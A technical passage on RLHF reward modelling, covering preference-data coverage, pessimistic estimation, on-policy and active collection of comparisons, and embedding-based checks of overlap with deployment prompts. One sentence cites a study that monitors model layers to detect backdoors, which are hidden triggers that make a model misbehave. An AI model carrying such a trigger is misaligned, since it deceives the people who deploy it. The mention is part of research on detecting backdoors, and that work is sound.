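Size and colour were perfectly correlated within each task, but in opposite directions, so the combined data included both large red and large blue cubes. The standard model could still learn a different colour rule for each task, much as the HH-RLHF models could learn each objective only on its usual prompts. The shared reason discouraged this by indicating that size mattered in both tasks, which helped the model use the overlap between them.

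The experiment doesn't show that reasons can replace overlap entirely. ReCouPLe learns its representation of trajectories from the same comparisons, and only the language model stays fixed. If large cubes were red in every task, the method could represent redness in the direction of "larger" and still fit every preference and reason. Ruling this out would require a representation that already connects "larger" to size.

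The reasons in these experiments were also synthetic and matched the reward that produced the labels. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or expensive. With language models, annotators also may not know why they chose an answer. Someone who favours long answers without realising it may write that the answer was "more thorough", which would train the reward model to rely on the wrong feature.

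Hwang and colleagues also tested a task that had no comparisons in the training data. They trained on pushing an object, pushing it past a wall, and lifting it past a wall, then tested on lifting it with no wall. The strict version of ReCouPLe chose the better trajectory 66% of the time, compared with 55% for the standard model. The training tasks had covered the new task's movements in other combinations, so the transfer depended on those movements keeping their value without the wall.

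## The case for measuring coverage and collecting new comparisons

Latent overlap either holds or fails, but a developer with a limited labelling budget also needs to know how precisely the comparisons determine each difference in reward. Offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed dataset without further trials, has methods for this that don't require guessing the next distribution. The developer calculates which reward differences the data determine, makes the policy cautious about the rest, and collects new comparisons to cover them.

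### The uncertainty of a reward difference

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y). Here φ lists the features of a response and θ contains the weights that training has to find. A comparison carries information only about the difference between the two responses' features, z = φ(x, A) − φ(x, B). Over n comparisons, the covariance of these differences is

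V = z₁z₁ᵀ + z₂z₂ᵀ + … + zₙzₙᵀ,

and the uncertainty of a new difference z is

u(z) = √( zᵀ V⁻¹ z ).

Zhu and colleagues divide V by n, which only moves a factor of √n to another part of their bound. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error in a predicted reward difference is at most u(z) times a second factor, which measures the overall error in the weights. They prove that, with high probability, this factor stays below a limit that depends on the number of features and the range of the rewards, but not on n. The uncertainty u(z) therefore shows which predictions are precise.

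Suppose a developer has 910 comparisons of answers to health questions. In 900 of them, the two answers differ by one unit of accuracy. In the other 10, they differ by one unit of caution, meaning how strongly they advise seeing a doctor. Then V is diag(900, 10), and the uncertainty is 1/√900 = 0.033 for accuracy and 1/√10 = 0.316 for caution. If annotators split about evenly, the standard errors of the two estimated weights are about twice as large, at 0.067 and 0.63. For caution, a 95% interval for the share of people who prefer the more cautious answer would run from 22% to 78%.

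Prompt overlap doesn't imply comparison overlap. If the prompts in deployment are exactly the same health questions, the prompt factor in the coverage coefficient is 1, its lowest possible value, even though the comparisons provide little information about caution.

The same calculation shows how much correlation between features increases uncertainty. If differences in truthfulness and instruction-following each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the uncertainty for an answer that gains one unit of truthfulness and loses one unit of instruction-following is √(20/n). With no correlation it is √(2/n), so the correlated data need ten times as many comparisons for the same precision.

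Learning a linear reward requires comparisons in every direction of the feature space, but not for every combination of features. That can still mean many comparisons. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, so the covariance V has no inverse with fewer than 4,096 comparisons. Zhu and colleagues deal with this by adding a small constant λ to the diagonal of V.

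### Concentrability

A policy doesn't need precise rewards for every possible response. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ask only that the comparisons cover one target policy, such as the best one. They measure this with a concentrability coefficient. Let e(x, y) be the true reward minus a candidate reward. When both policies answer the same prompts, the coefficient is

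C = the largest value, over candidate rewards, of E[ e(x, y) − e(x, y′) ] / √( E[ (e(x, A) − e(x, B))² ] ),

where y comes from the target policy, y′ comes from a reference policy, and A and B are the compared responses. If the largest value is negative, C is zero.

The numerator and denominator of this fraction, unlike the absolute error in the coverage bound, contain only differences between answers to the same prompt, which comparisons can reveal.

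For a linear reward, C is at most the uncertainty, calculated with V/n, of the average feature difference between target and reference. In the health example, this upper bound is 1.01 for a policy that is one unit more accurate than the reference and 9.5 for one that is one unit more cautious. A root-mean-square error of 0.1 on the compared differences could therefore become an average error of 0.95 for the more cautious policy.

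If the reward can be any function, one response's reward can't be inferred from another's, and in the worst case C rises to the square root of the largest density ratio between the target policy's responses and those in the data. If a response involves 20 independent choices, each twice as likely under the target policy as in the data, the ratio for the complete response is about a million. Zhan and colleagues prove that in some problems, even with good coverage of the separate steps, the error stays above a fixed level however many comparisons there are. This can happen even when the reward is a sum over steps, because annotators judge only the whole response.

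### Pessimistic estimation

Ordinary training returns the most likely weights and ignores how uncertain they are. Zhu and colleagues keep every set of weights inside a confidence region and give each policy the lowest score that any of them allows:

cautious score = estimated score − k × u(z),

where z is the policy's average feature difference from a reference and k is the size of the region.

The reference matters because comparisons don't determine the score of any single response. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, two answers have the features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives information only about the second weight. The first answer's score therefore has unlimited uncertainty, while its advantage over the second answer has an uncertainty of at most 1. They suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

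Suppose the reward model estimates that an extra unit of accuracy is worth 1.0 and an extra unit of caution is worth 1.5. Ordinary training would make the policy more cautious. With k = 4, the pessimistic estimates are 0.87 for accuracy and 0.24 for caution, so pessimistic training would make the policy more accurate instead.

Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses in which the policy from ordinary training falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. Ordinary training doesn't discount a response that annotators have rarely compared, so one lucky win can put that response ahead of one with hundreds of wins. The pessimistic policy does discount such responses, and its shortfall shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. They also prove that, when the data cover the best policy, no method can improve on this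 rate by more than a constant factor.

Zhan and colleagues extend pessimism to nonlinear rewards. They keep every reward function that explains the labels almost as well as the best one, then choose the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over the reference. The comparisons now determine most of the set of reward functions, which partly answers the complaint by Mandal and colleagues that nobody knows how to choose one. The developer still has to decide how much worse than the best fit a reward function may be. In the theory, this margin depends on the complexity of the reward class, which is easy to bound for linear rewards but hard to calculate for a large network. Finding the policy is also computationally hard in general, so Zhan and colleagues suggest an approximation that turns the constraint into a penalty.

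If the reference is the distribution that produced the compared responses, their guarantee implies that, with high probability, the trained policy is at least as good on average as those responses. But the number of comparisons needed grows with the square of a factor κ, which is large when some choices are nearly certain. This factor is 5.1 for rewards that span 1 unit and 22 for rewards that span 3 units, so the wider span needs about 19 times as many comparisons.

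If caution really is worth 1.5, the pessimistic policy chooses the worse answer, and it will keep doing so until someone labels more pairs that differ in caution.

### Coverage that improves with more prompts

Recovering every weight takes more than covering one policy. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, start from the strict condition that the features of a policy's responses vary by at least σ in every direction, averaged over prompts. With enough prompts, training then recovers the true weights exactly, with high probability. Recovery can be exact because they assume that the true reward of any response is available during training, without label noise. The number of prompts required grows with the number of features and roughly quadruples when σ halves.

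They consider the strict condition unrealistic because the features of real prompts and responses occupy only part of the space. Their relaxed version splits each feature vector into a part the training data cover and a residual. It requires the largest residual to shrink at least as fast as 1/n, where n is now the number of prompts. The policy's shortfall then shrinks like 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, with no direct dependence on the number of features.

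Uneven coverage still matters because it increases a constant in the error bound. If the feature covariance were diag(900, 10), one part of that constant would be about 4,000 times as large as under equal coverage, and the corresponding part of the bound would be 64 times as large.

A developer who relies on the relaxed condition also assumes much of what they would want to find out. The condition applies to every prompt and response, so it fails if legal answers have a feature of their own and the training pool contains no legal questions. Adding more prompts from the same pool leaves that residual unchanged. Li and colleagues confirm the predicted rate in simulations with 24 and 32 dimensions, but they designed those simulations to satisfy the condition.

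### How on-policy collection improves coverage

On-policy collection means that annotators compare responses from the current policy, not from the one that existed before training. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain why this can help even without any deliberate exploration. They study a version of DPO that repeats three steps:

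1. Sample two responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Have an annotator label the preferred one.
3. Update the policy on the new batch and return to step 1.

If the first batch is large enough, the updated policy is closer to the target. Its responses then vary in the ways that matter for the target, so the next batch is more informative and the next update more accurate. Training on the original policy's responses doesn't have this benefit because coverage stays the same.

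Kim and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an offline method needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons to reduce the error in the weights to ε, where C measures how poorly the initial policy covers the target. On-policy DPO needs about the larger of R²/ε² and C log(R/ε), where R is an upper bound on the initial distance from the target. With R = 3, C = 400 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants and further logarithms, these formulas give 40,000 comparisons for the offline method and 1,360 for on-policy DPO. Both methods need about C comparisons before they learn anything reliable.

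In their main language-model experiment, Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on prompts from UltraFeedback, with labels from the reward model ArmoRM. The table gives the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction-following, corrected for answer length. It also gives the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

| Training | Win rate (%) | TruthfulQA (%) |
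|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 32.0 | 52.5 |
| Off-policy DPO, three passes | 41.3 | 57.2 |
| On-policy DPO, round 1 | 39.8 | 53.6 |
| On-policy DPO, round 2 | 43.2 | 54.9 |
| On-policy DPO, round 3 | 45.4 | 55.5 |

On-policy training scored 4.2 points higher than off-policy training on win rate and 1.6 points lower on TruthfulQA. The higher win rate is consistent with the theory, but extra labels, not just better coverage, could explain it. The on-policy method labelled new pairs in each round, while the off-policy method made three passes over the same data. A fairer test would give both methods the same number of labels.

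The experiment also avoids the problem of reward-model error. ArmoRM can score any new response immediately, and the theory assumes that the annotator's choices follow the true preferences. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that if those choices don't, the policy converges to the preferences of whoever supplies the labels. A developer who wants to correct a reward model this way has to pay people to judge the new responses.

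The prompt distribution stays fixed in both the theory and the experiment, so the results concern response shift and not prompt shift.

### Choosing which comparisons to label

On-policy collection labels the pairs of responses the policy generates, while active learning selects which pairs to label. Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt and two responses whose feature difference has the largest uncertainty u(z). In the health example, those are pairs that differ in caution. Thirty such comparisons would halve the uncertainty about caution, from 0.316 to 0.158, while thirty more about accuracy would reduce the uncertainty about accuracy only from 0.0333 to 0.0328.

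Optimal design is a way to plan a whole batch of comparisons at once. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of the information matrix, which shrinks the volume of the confidence region. If every comparison is equally informative, the determinant in the example is proportional to 900 × 10 = 9,000. One more comparison about caution raises this to 9,900, while one more about accuracy raises it to only 9,010. A G-optimal design minimises the largest uncertainty among the candidate differences. With 910 labels and only these two kinds of comparison, the G-optimal design has 455 of each, and both uncertainties are 0.047. Accuracy is measured a little less precisely than before, but the uncertainty about caution falls by a factor of almost seven.

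Some comparisons are more informative than others. Liu and colleagues give the information in one comparison as p(1 − p)zzᵀ, where p is the probability that annotators prefer the first response and z is the difference between the two responses' features. Information increases with the feature difference but decreases as the annotators' choice becomes more predictable. If each unit of caution is worth one unit of reward, the information is 0.20 for responses that differ by one unit of caution, peaks at 0.44 for a difference of 2.4 units, and falls to 0.17 at five. The developer has to calculate p from the current reward model, so a poor early estimate can lead to a poor choice of comparisons.

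Other rules choose the pair whose label is hardest to predict. That can waste money on pairs of answers that divide people evenly, since the hundredth label will be as unpredictable as the first. A rule based on u(z) avoids this because u(z) falls as labels accumulate. But it may select strange texts just because nothing like them is in the data, even if no user would ever see them. The candidates should therefore come from expected deployment prompts and plausible responses.

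The choice of annotator matters too. In some models, each annotator has a reliability β that multiplies the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula. For two nearly equal answers, an annotator with β = 2 provides four times as much information as one with β = 1. Liu and colleagues describe methods that select the comparison and the annotator together. But selecting for reliability can worsen the mismatch between expert annotators and lay users.

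Annotators can also rank several responses to one prompt. Ranking four responses gives six pairs, but only three of the feature differences are independent. Zhu and colleagues show that training on the six pairs separately works, but that fitting the full ranking makes better use of large samples. They say their results also extend to comparisons between answers to different prompts. If people can make such comparisons sensibly, they could help determine the constants that ordinary labels leave undetermined.

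Kim and colleagues combine optimal design with on-policy collection. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed design that chooses both prompts and responses. In theory, two rounds are enough, and the number of comparisons needed no longer depends on how well the initial policy covers the target. The developer can calculate the design before training, but has to solve an optimisation problem for every prompt over all its possible responses. The paper's language-model experiments tested on-policy sampling but not this design, so they provide no evidence that selecting comparisons improves a language model.

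### Networks whose features change in training

The formula for u(z) assumes a fixed φ, but in InstructGPT, OpenAI's early RLHF system, training the reward model also changed the features. Zhu and colleagues say they fix φ to simplify the theory, and that their pessimistic method may not be directly usable with a neural network. Liu and colleagues say researchers have not fully studied how good the local approximations behind optimal design are for deep networks.

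If training shrinks the caution feature to a tenth of its size in every response, the collected differences and the new one shrink by the same factor. Without a constant added to the diagonal of V, the uncertainty about caution therefore stays at 0.316. With 1 added to each diagonal entry, it falls from 0.302 to 0.095, and the developer would conclude that coverage had improved threefold, although no labels had been added. In the extreme case, the network stops representing caution at all. Two answers that differ only in caution then have the same features and an uncertainty of zero, even though the reward model can't distinguish them.

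Neural reward models are likely to have this problem, because a feature that matters in only 10 of 910 labels has little influence on training. Freezing the features doesn't add any that the embedding lacks. Zhan and colleagues' coefficient doesn't require fixed features, but calculating it would mean searching over every reward function the network can represent.

Given this objection, the guarantee doesn't hold for an ordinary neural reward model. But u(z) may still be useful for ranking candidate comparisons if the developer recalculates it after training and checks it against features from another model.

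### Policies that move after the measurement

Coverage depends on the policy as well as the data. Tang and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which the policy moves towards responses where the reward model is less reliable, and further optimisation amplifies the error.

Suppose that when the developer measures coverage, the policy's answers are on average 0.5 units more accurate and 0.1 units more cautious than the reference, and the uncertainty is 0.036. If the reward model overrates caution, optimisation may raise the difference in caution to 2 units. The uncertainty then rises to 0.633, even though the comparisons haven't changed. If the reward model had underrated caution, the policy would have become less cautious instead, so optimisation tends to move the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates.

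Pessimistic training addresses this objection in principle, because the penalty applies to every policy the optimiser evaluates. Most RLHF systems instead use a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the original one. Zhu and colleagues see their analysis as justifying such penalties. But a KL penalty is a crude substitute, because it limits equally large changes towards accuracy and towards caution in the same way, even though the change towards caution is nearly ten times as uncertain.

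Collecting new comparisons after each update reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the last update always comes after the last labels. More rounds also don't guarantee improvement. When Kim and colleagues ran REBEL on-policy, its win rate rose to 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. They attribute the decline to REBEL measuring each change from the latest policy. In their account, this counts the reward again in every round, and the policy collapses towards a few high-scoring responses.

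Measuring coverage again is much cheaper than labelling. The covariance V and the uncertainty u(z) depend only on the texts, so a developer can recalculate u(z) for every saved version of the policy without annotators. In the example, the developer would see the rise from 0.036 to 0.633 before anyone had judged a new answer.

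## Estimating overlap between comparisons and deployment prompts in an embedding

Calculating the uncertainty u(z) requires pairs of responses and a reward that is linear in fixed features. Many developers start with only a set of labelled comparisons and a log of deployment prompts. They can still use a trained network to convert each text into a vector, called an embedding, and check whether the deployment embeddings lie where the labelled ones do.

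*Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) separates two problems that such a check can reveal. Support is missing if deployment contains inputs that the labelled data cannot contain. Overlap is thin if the labelled data can contain those inputs but rarely do, which makes their density ratios very large. More data from the same source reduce the noise caused by thin overlap but cannot supply missing support. The paper also notes that positivity, concentrability and effective sample size, terms from different fields, all measure the same closeness between labelled and deployment data.

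A developer can run the whole check in eight steps:

1. Decide whether to embed the prompt alone, the prompt with one response, or the whole comparison.
2. Choose a network and several of its layers.
3. Draw one random sample of labelled comparisons and another of recent deployment prompts, and remove duplicates.
4. If the embedding includes responses, sample them from the current policy for each deployment prompt.
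5. Train a classifier to tell the two samples apart, convert its odds into density ratios, and calculate the effective sample size.
6. Measure how far each deployment input lies from the labelled data, and count those beyond a threshold set on held-out labelled inputs.
7. Repeat the estimates on resampled data to get intervals, and on two random halves of the labelled data to see what they look like without any shift.
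8. Sort the deployment inputs with the highest ratios and distances by topic, and read some from each topic.

### Choosing the text, the network and the layer

Embedding only the prompts measures prompt shift and requires only the log. The reward model scores a prompt together with a response, so embedding both also measures response shift. Embedding the whole comparison comes closest to measuring latent overlap, and only this choice would reveal, for example, that every coding prompt came with either two long answers or two short ones. To embed a comparison, the developer can concatenate the two responses' vectors and include each comparison in both orders, so that the arbitrary order has no effect.

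The network can hide a gap just as coarse categories can. If 1% of deployment prompts are legal questions and the network gives them the same vectors as writing requests, every density ratio is finite even though the comparisons contain no legal questions.

An embedding can also preserve irrelevant differences between the samples. If every deployment prompt begins with the product's standing instructions, the comparison and deployment vectors may not overlap anywhere, even if users ask the questions that annotators saw. Chen and colleagues treat this as a third kind of failure, in which two distributions concentrate on different lower-dimensional sets and have no density ratio. Removing the instructions, or adding them to both samples, solves the problem.

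The reward model is one source of embeddings. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) freezes the reward model Starling-RM-7B and adds a single classification layer that takes the last layer's vector for the final token. Trained on synthetic outliers, this layer flags inputs from categories on which performance is poor. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) averaged the token vectors in a reward model's next-to-last layer and measured each response's cosine distance from the training data's average, but their reward models disagreed more on responses closer to that average. Because reward training can remove a feature such as caution from these vectors, the developer should repeat the check with a general text-embedding model that was not involved in the reward training.

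No layer is best for every network. *LPDS* (2026), which measures how unusual a language model's answers to reasoning problems are, uses a layer about two-thirds of the way through, chosen after initial experiments. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) monitors all layers for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), because the signal appeared in the middle layers of Llama-3, the middle-to-late layers of Qwen and the late layers of Gemma-2. A change of topic may show up in different layers than a backdoor does. A developer can estimate overlap at a middle layer, a layer two-thirds of the way through and the last layer, and report the range. If the effective sample size is 6,800 at one layer and 900 at another, it is worth examining the texts responsible for the difference before reporting either number.

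### Simulating the missing responses

Deployment prompts usually come with only the one response that the product gave, so the developer samples two responses to each prompt from the current policy. These pairs stand in for the ones the reward model will have to rank, and they go out of date whenever the policy changes. Because neither the prompts nor the sampled pairs have labels, the developer can use them to detect prompt shift and response shift but not preference shift.

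With a small labelled sample from deployment, one can estimate the density ratio of the whole comparison, including its label. *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models under Deployment Distribution Shift* (Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues, 2025) does this and uses the ratio to weight DPO training. It represents each comparison by its DPO loss, or by the implicit rewards of its two responses, rather than by an embedding. The method builds on *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift* (2020), which estimated weights by matching either hidden-layer outputs or loss values between training and validation data.

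One or two numbers per comparison are much easier to handle than thousands, but they give the same weight to a health comparison and a coding comparison with the same loss. In Lodkaew and colleagues' experiments, the choice of density-ratio estimator made no significant difference, but results got worse as the shift grew. The method also assumes that the training data cover everything in deployment, so it can't be used to test for missing support.

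### Separating the two samples with a classifier

The classifier learns to estimate s(x), the probability that an input x came from the deployment sample rather than the labelled one. Its odds give the density ratio after a correction for the sizes of the two samples:

w(x) = s(x) / (1 − s(x)) × n_lab / n_dep.

In the three-category example, suppose the developer has 10,000 labelled prompts, including 1,000 health prompts, and 5,000 deployment prompts, including 1,500 health prompts. A perfect classifier then gives a health prompt a score of 0.6, which is odds of 1.5. Multiplying the odds by 2, the ratio of labelled to deployment prompts, gives the correct ratio of 3.

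The classifier's accuracy on new inputs also gives a lower limit on the total variation distance (TV). With samples of equal size, the best possible accuracy is ½ (1 + TV), which is 60% in the example. No real classifier is more accurate than this on new inputs, apart from sampling error. Chen and colleagues use 1 − TV as an overlap coefficient, which is 0.8 here.

High accuracy on the training inputs is not evidence that the two samples differ, because a linear classifier with 4,096 features can perfectly separate almost any 4,097 inputs, even if they were assigned to the samples at random. The usual remedy is to split the data into five parts and score each part with a classifier trained on the other four. All prompts from one user should go into the same part, because the classifier could otherwise rely on features of the user instead of the kind of question.

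An accurate classifier can still give inaccurate ratios, because a small change in score can change the ratio a lot. With equal sample sizes, scores of 0.75 and 0.80 give ratios of 3 and 4, while scores of 0.990 and 0.995 give 99 and 199. The scores therefore have to be calibrated, so that about three-quarters of held-out inputs scored around 0.75 come from deployment. If the observed shares don't match the scores, the developer can fit a simple curve from scores to shares on one held-out set and check it on another. Even then, very high scores remain doubtful because few labelled inputs receive them.

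The approach works worst when the samples are far apart. Chen and colleagues describe a "density chasm", in which the inputs that would determine the ratio are extremely rare in both distributions. The classifier is then right almost every time, but its accuracy is little evidence of whether a ratio should be a thousand or a million. A simple classifier can also miss small categories. If 100 of 10,000 deployment prompts are legal questions, its loss barely rises when it gives them the same score as writing requests. A more flexible classifier is more likely to single them out, but needs more data to stay calibrated.

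### Effective sample size

Weighted comparisons are worth fewer than their number, because those with large weights dominate the average. For weights w₁ to wₙ, the effective sample size is

ESS = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²).

Of the 10,000 comparisons in the example, the 6,000 about coding each have a weight of 0.67, the 3,000 about writing have a weight of 1, and the 1,000 about health have a weight of 3. The weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to 14,667, so the effective sample size is about 6,800. With exact weights, the effective sample size equals the number of comparisons divided by C_prompt², the square of the prompt factor that Tang and colleagues use to bound how much reward-model error can grow.

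A weighted average of the loss over these 10,000 comparisons is about as precise as a plain average over 6,800 comparisons on deployment prompts, provided the loss varies by a similar amount in each category. The 6,800 figure doesn't apply within categories, and the developer still has only 1,000 comparisons about health.

The size of the deployment sample also limits precision. With 2,000 deployment prompts sorted correctly into the three categories, the 95% interval for the effective sample size runs from about 6,400 to 7,300. For a classifier on an embedding, the developer can get an interval by resampling users from both samples a few hundred times, retraining the classifier each time, and taking the middle 95% of the results. This interval covers only sampling error. It doesn't account for topics missing from both samples or for an embedding that merges two topics.

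As with total variation, sampling error can look like a shift. If 10,000 labelled prompts and 2,000 deployment prompts come from the same 1,000 equally common categories, chance alone reduces the effective sample size to about 5,900. When the developer splits the labelled data at random to measure this noise, the sizes of the two parts should have the same ratio as those of the real samples.

### Clipping the weights

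Developers often cap the largest weights to stop a few comparisons from dominating. In the example, a cap of 2 reduces the health weight from 3 to 2 and raises the effective sample size from 6,800 to 8,400. Health comparisons then have 22% of the total weight, although 30% of deployment prompts are about health, so the higher effective sample size corresponds to a milder shift than the real one. Developers can show this difference by reporting the effective sample size with and without the cap, along with the share of weight the cap removed (10% here).

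Theory explains the appeal of a cap. In the error bound of *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the error from limited data is proportional to the largest weight. That method calculates the response part of the ratio directly, without a classifier, by dividing the probabilities of the two responses under the current policy by their probabilities under the old one:

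w = π(A|x) π(B|x) / ( π_ref(A|x) π_ref(B|x) ).

Weighting pairs of responses makes the weights more uneven than weighting single responses would. Suppose, as before, that the old policy wrote long answers 10% of the time and the current one writes them 70% of the time. A pair of long answers then has a weight of 49. About 100 of 10,000 comparisons are such pairs, and they account for 49% of the total weight. The effective sample size is 400, or 270 after including the prompt shift.

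The problem is worse for real responses because the ratios multiply from token to token. A chi-squared distance of only 0.01 per token reduces the effective sample size of 10,000 comparisons to about 190 for two 200-token answers, according to a formula that Chen and colleagues give for independent steps. With two 500-token answers, a single comparison can carry almost all the weight.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* deals with this by flattening the weights in all its language-model experiments, raising them to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of one million into 1.014. It also divides by a mixture of 90% old and 10% new probabilities, which keeps the ratio below 10. Flattened weights may help training, but they would give an effective sample size close to the full 10,000 however poor the overlap was, so that calculation has to use the original ratios. For long answers, estimating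 the ratio in an embedding makes more sense, because different wordings of the same answer can lie close together there.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the two samples without training a classifier. It uses a kernel k(u, v), a function that measures the similarity of two vectors. A common choice falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between the vectors grows, at a rate set by a bandwidth h:

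k(u, v) = exp( −‖u − v‖² / 2h² ).

If X and X′ are independent labelled inputs and Z and Z′ are independent deployment inputs, then

MMD² = E[ k(X, X′) ] + E[ k(Z, Z′) ] − 2 E[ k(X, Z) ].

The result is zero if inputs from different samples are, on average, as similar as inputs from the same sample. In the three-category example, with a similarity of 1 within a category and 0 between categories, MMD² is the sum of the squared differences between the samples' category shares, which is 0.2² + 0² + 0.2² = 0.08.

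MMD measures little more than the difference between the two averages when the bandwidth is very large. If the bandwidth is very small, each text resembles only itself and the estimate is mostly noise. A common starting point is the median distance between pairs of inputs, and the developer can also try half and twice that value.

To test whether a result could be due to chance, the developer shuffles inputs between the samples many times and recalculates MMD each time. *Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG* (2025) uses a bootstrap version of this test to compare a prompt's token vectors with those of its response, treating a large distance as a sign that the prompt doesn't support the response. Vectors from selected attention heads, which are parts of a layer, gave better detection than vectors from whole layers. With thousands of prompts, however, a p-value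 can be tiny even when the shift makes no practical difference, so it is more useful to compare MMD with its value for two random halves of the data.

MMD also gives little weight to small categories. If 1% of deployment prompts change from coding to legal questions, MMD² rises from 0.080 to 0.084. Legal questions, the missing category, contribute only 0.0001 of this increase directly, and the rest comes from the slightly larger fall in coding's share.

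### Distance from the labelled inputs

Other methods score each deployment input separately. The Mahalanobis distance fits a single bell-shaped distribution to the labelled vectors and measures how far an input z lies from its centre, allowing for the spread in each direction:

D²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

Here μ is the average of the labelled vectors and Σ is their covariance. The formula resembles the one for u(z), but it describes where single inputs lie, while u(z) depends on the differences between compared responses.

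The Mahalanobis distance can miss gaps in the middle of the data because it assumes one centre. Suppose that along one direction of the embedding, half the labelled prompts cluster around −3 and the other half around 3, each cluster with a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean is 0, so a legal question at 0 gets a distance of zero, although both cluster centres are six within-cluster standard deviations away.

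Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this error. It measures how far an input is from its k-th closest labelled input, where k might be 10. Using the tenth neighbour rather than the first prevents one stray comparison from making a region look covered. These distances shrink as the labelled sample grows, so the developer should use the same sample size when comparing distances from two dates. The search also treats all directions in the embedding alike, so a prompt in an unfamiliar writing style may seem far from the data even if style doesn't affect which answer people prefer.

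Either method needs a threshold, commonly set so that 95% of held-out labelled inputs fall within it. That threshold therefore flags about 5% of inputs that haven't shifted.

### A test on news articles and translations

In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) tested these distances on embeddings from PEGASUS, a summarisation model fine-tuned on a collection of BBC news articles called XSUM. They fitted each method to 100,000 embedded articles and set its threshold to accept 95% of held-out articles. They then tested it on texts from other collections: CNN and Daily Mail articles, articles from 38 publications (Newsroom), Reddit posts, and casual dialogues (Samsum). The table shows the percentage of these texts that each method wrongly accepted, using embeddings of the input text.

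| Method | CNN and Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit | Dialogues | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 92.2 | 64.0 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 39.7 |
| Nearest neighbour | 99.4 | 88.5 | 51.3 | 3.1 | 60.6 |
| Deep SVDD | 74.2 | 36.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 27.8 |
| AP-OOD | 12.9 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.7 |

Deep SVDD trains a network to map normal inputs into a small region. Hofmann and colleagues propose a method called AP-OOD. The simple distances detect dialogues almost perfectly but miss nearly all the articles from another news publisher. Even a change of publisher can matter. Hofmann and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a summariser trained on BBC articles often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted".

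They attribute the weak results to averaging. The other methods reduce a text to the average of its token vectors, and quite different texts can have the same average. In their illustration, normal texts have one token near (1, 1) and another near (−1, −1), while foreign texts have tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1), so both kinds average close to (0, 0). AP-OOD can tell them apart because it learns which tokens to emphasise before combining them.

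The ranking of the simple methods changes with the embedding. On vectors from the generated summaries, nearest neighbour missed 39.0% of foreign texts and Mahalanobis 41.5%. All methods did badly on English-to-French translation. With input embeddings, Mahalanobis missed 80.5% of foreign texts, nearest neighbour 80.3% and AP-OOD 75.3%. We can't assume from the summarisation results that AP-OOD would find 95% of unfamiliar prompts for a general assistant, because PEGASUS is a specialised summariser trained on a narrow collection and an assistant's prompts are much more varied. Hofmann and colleagues also doubt how far results on particular datasets indicate a general ability to detect unfamiliar inputs.

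### What a missing category does to each estimate

Averages and counts can look reassuring even when one category has no labels. The table below compares the estimates before and after 1% of deployment prompts change from coding to legal questions, when the comparisons contain no legal questions. It assumes that the labelled and deployment samples are the same size and the embedding separates the categories. The average nearest-neighbour distance is 1 for covered prompts and 4 for legal ones, and all legal prompts lie beyond the threshold. The classifier gives legal prompts a score of 0.99.

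| Estimate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible classifier accuracy | 60.0% | 60.5% |
| ESS from the labelled inputs | 6,818 | 6,743 |
| MMD² | 0.080 | 0.084 |
| Average nearest-neighbour distance | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Deployment inputs beyond the threshold | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| ESS from the deployment inputs | 6,818 | 4,092 |

The usual effective sample size hardly changes because it uses only the weights of labelled inputs, and none of those is a legal question. For the last row, the developer instead divides 10,000 by the average ratio over deployment inputs. When overlap is complete, this average equals the average squared ratio over labelled inputs, since both equal 1 + χ², so the two versions should agree. Legal questions, with an estimated ratio of 99, raise the average over deployment inputs from 1.47 to 2.44. A large difference between the two versions suggests missing support,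 although a badly calibrated classifier can also cause one.

Only about one in six flagged prompts is a legal question, because the threshold also flags 5% of prompts on other topics. If the developer sorts the flagged prompts by topic, the legal group still stands out, because the method flagged every legal question.

The developer needs 299 deployment prompts to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one from a category with a 1% share, and nearly 3,000 for a category with a 0.1% share. One example isn't enough to identify a topic, so several thousand prompts is a sensible minimum. If a random sample of 10,000 labelled prompts contains no legal questions, their share of the labelled prompts is at most 0.03%, with 95% confidence.

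### Describing the region that both samples cover

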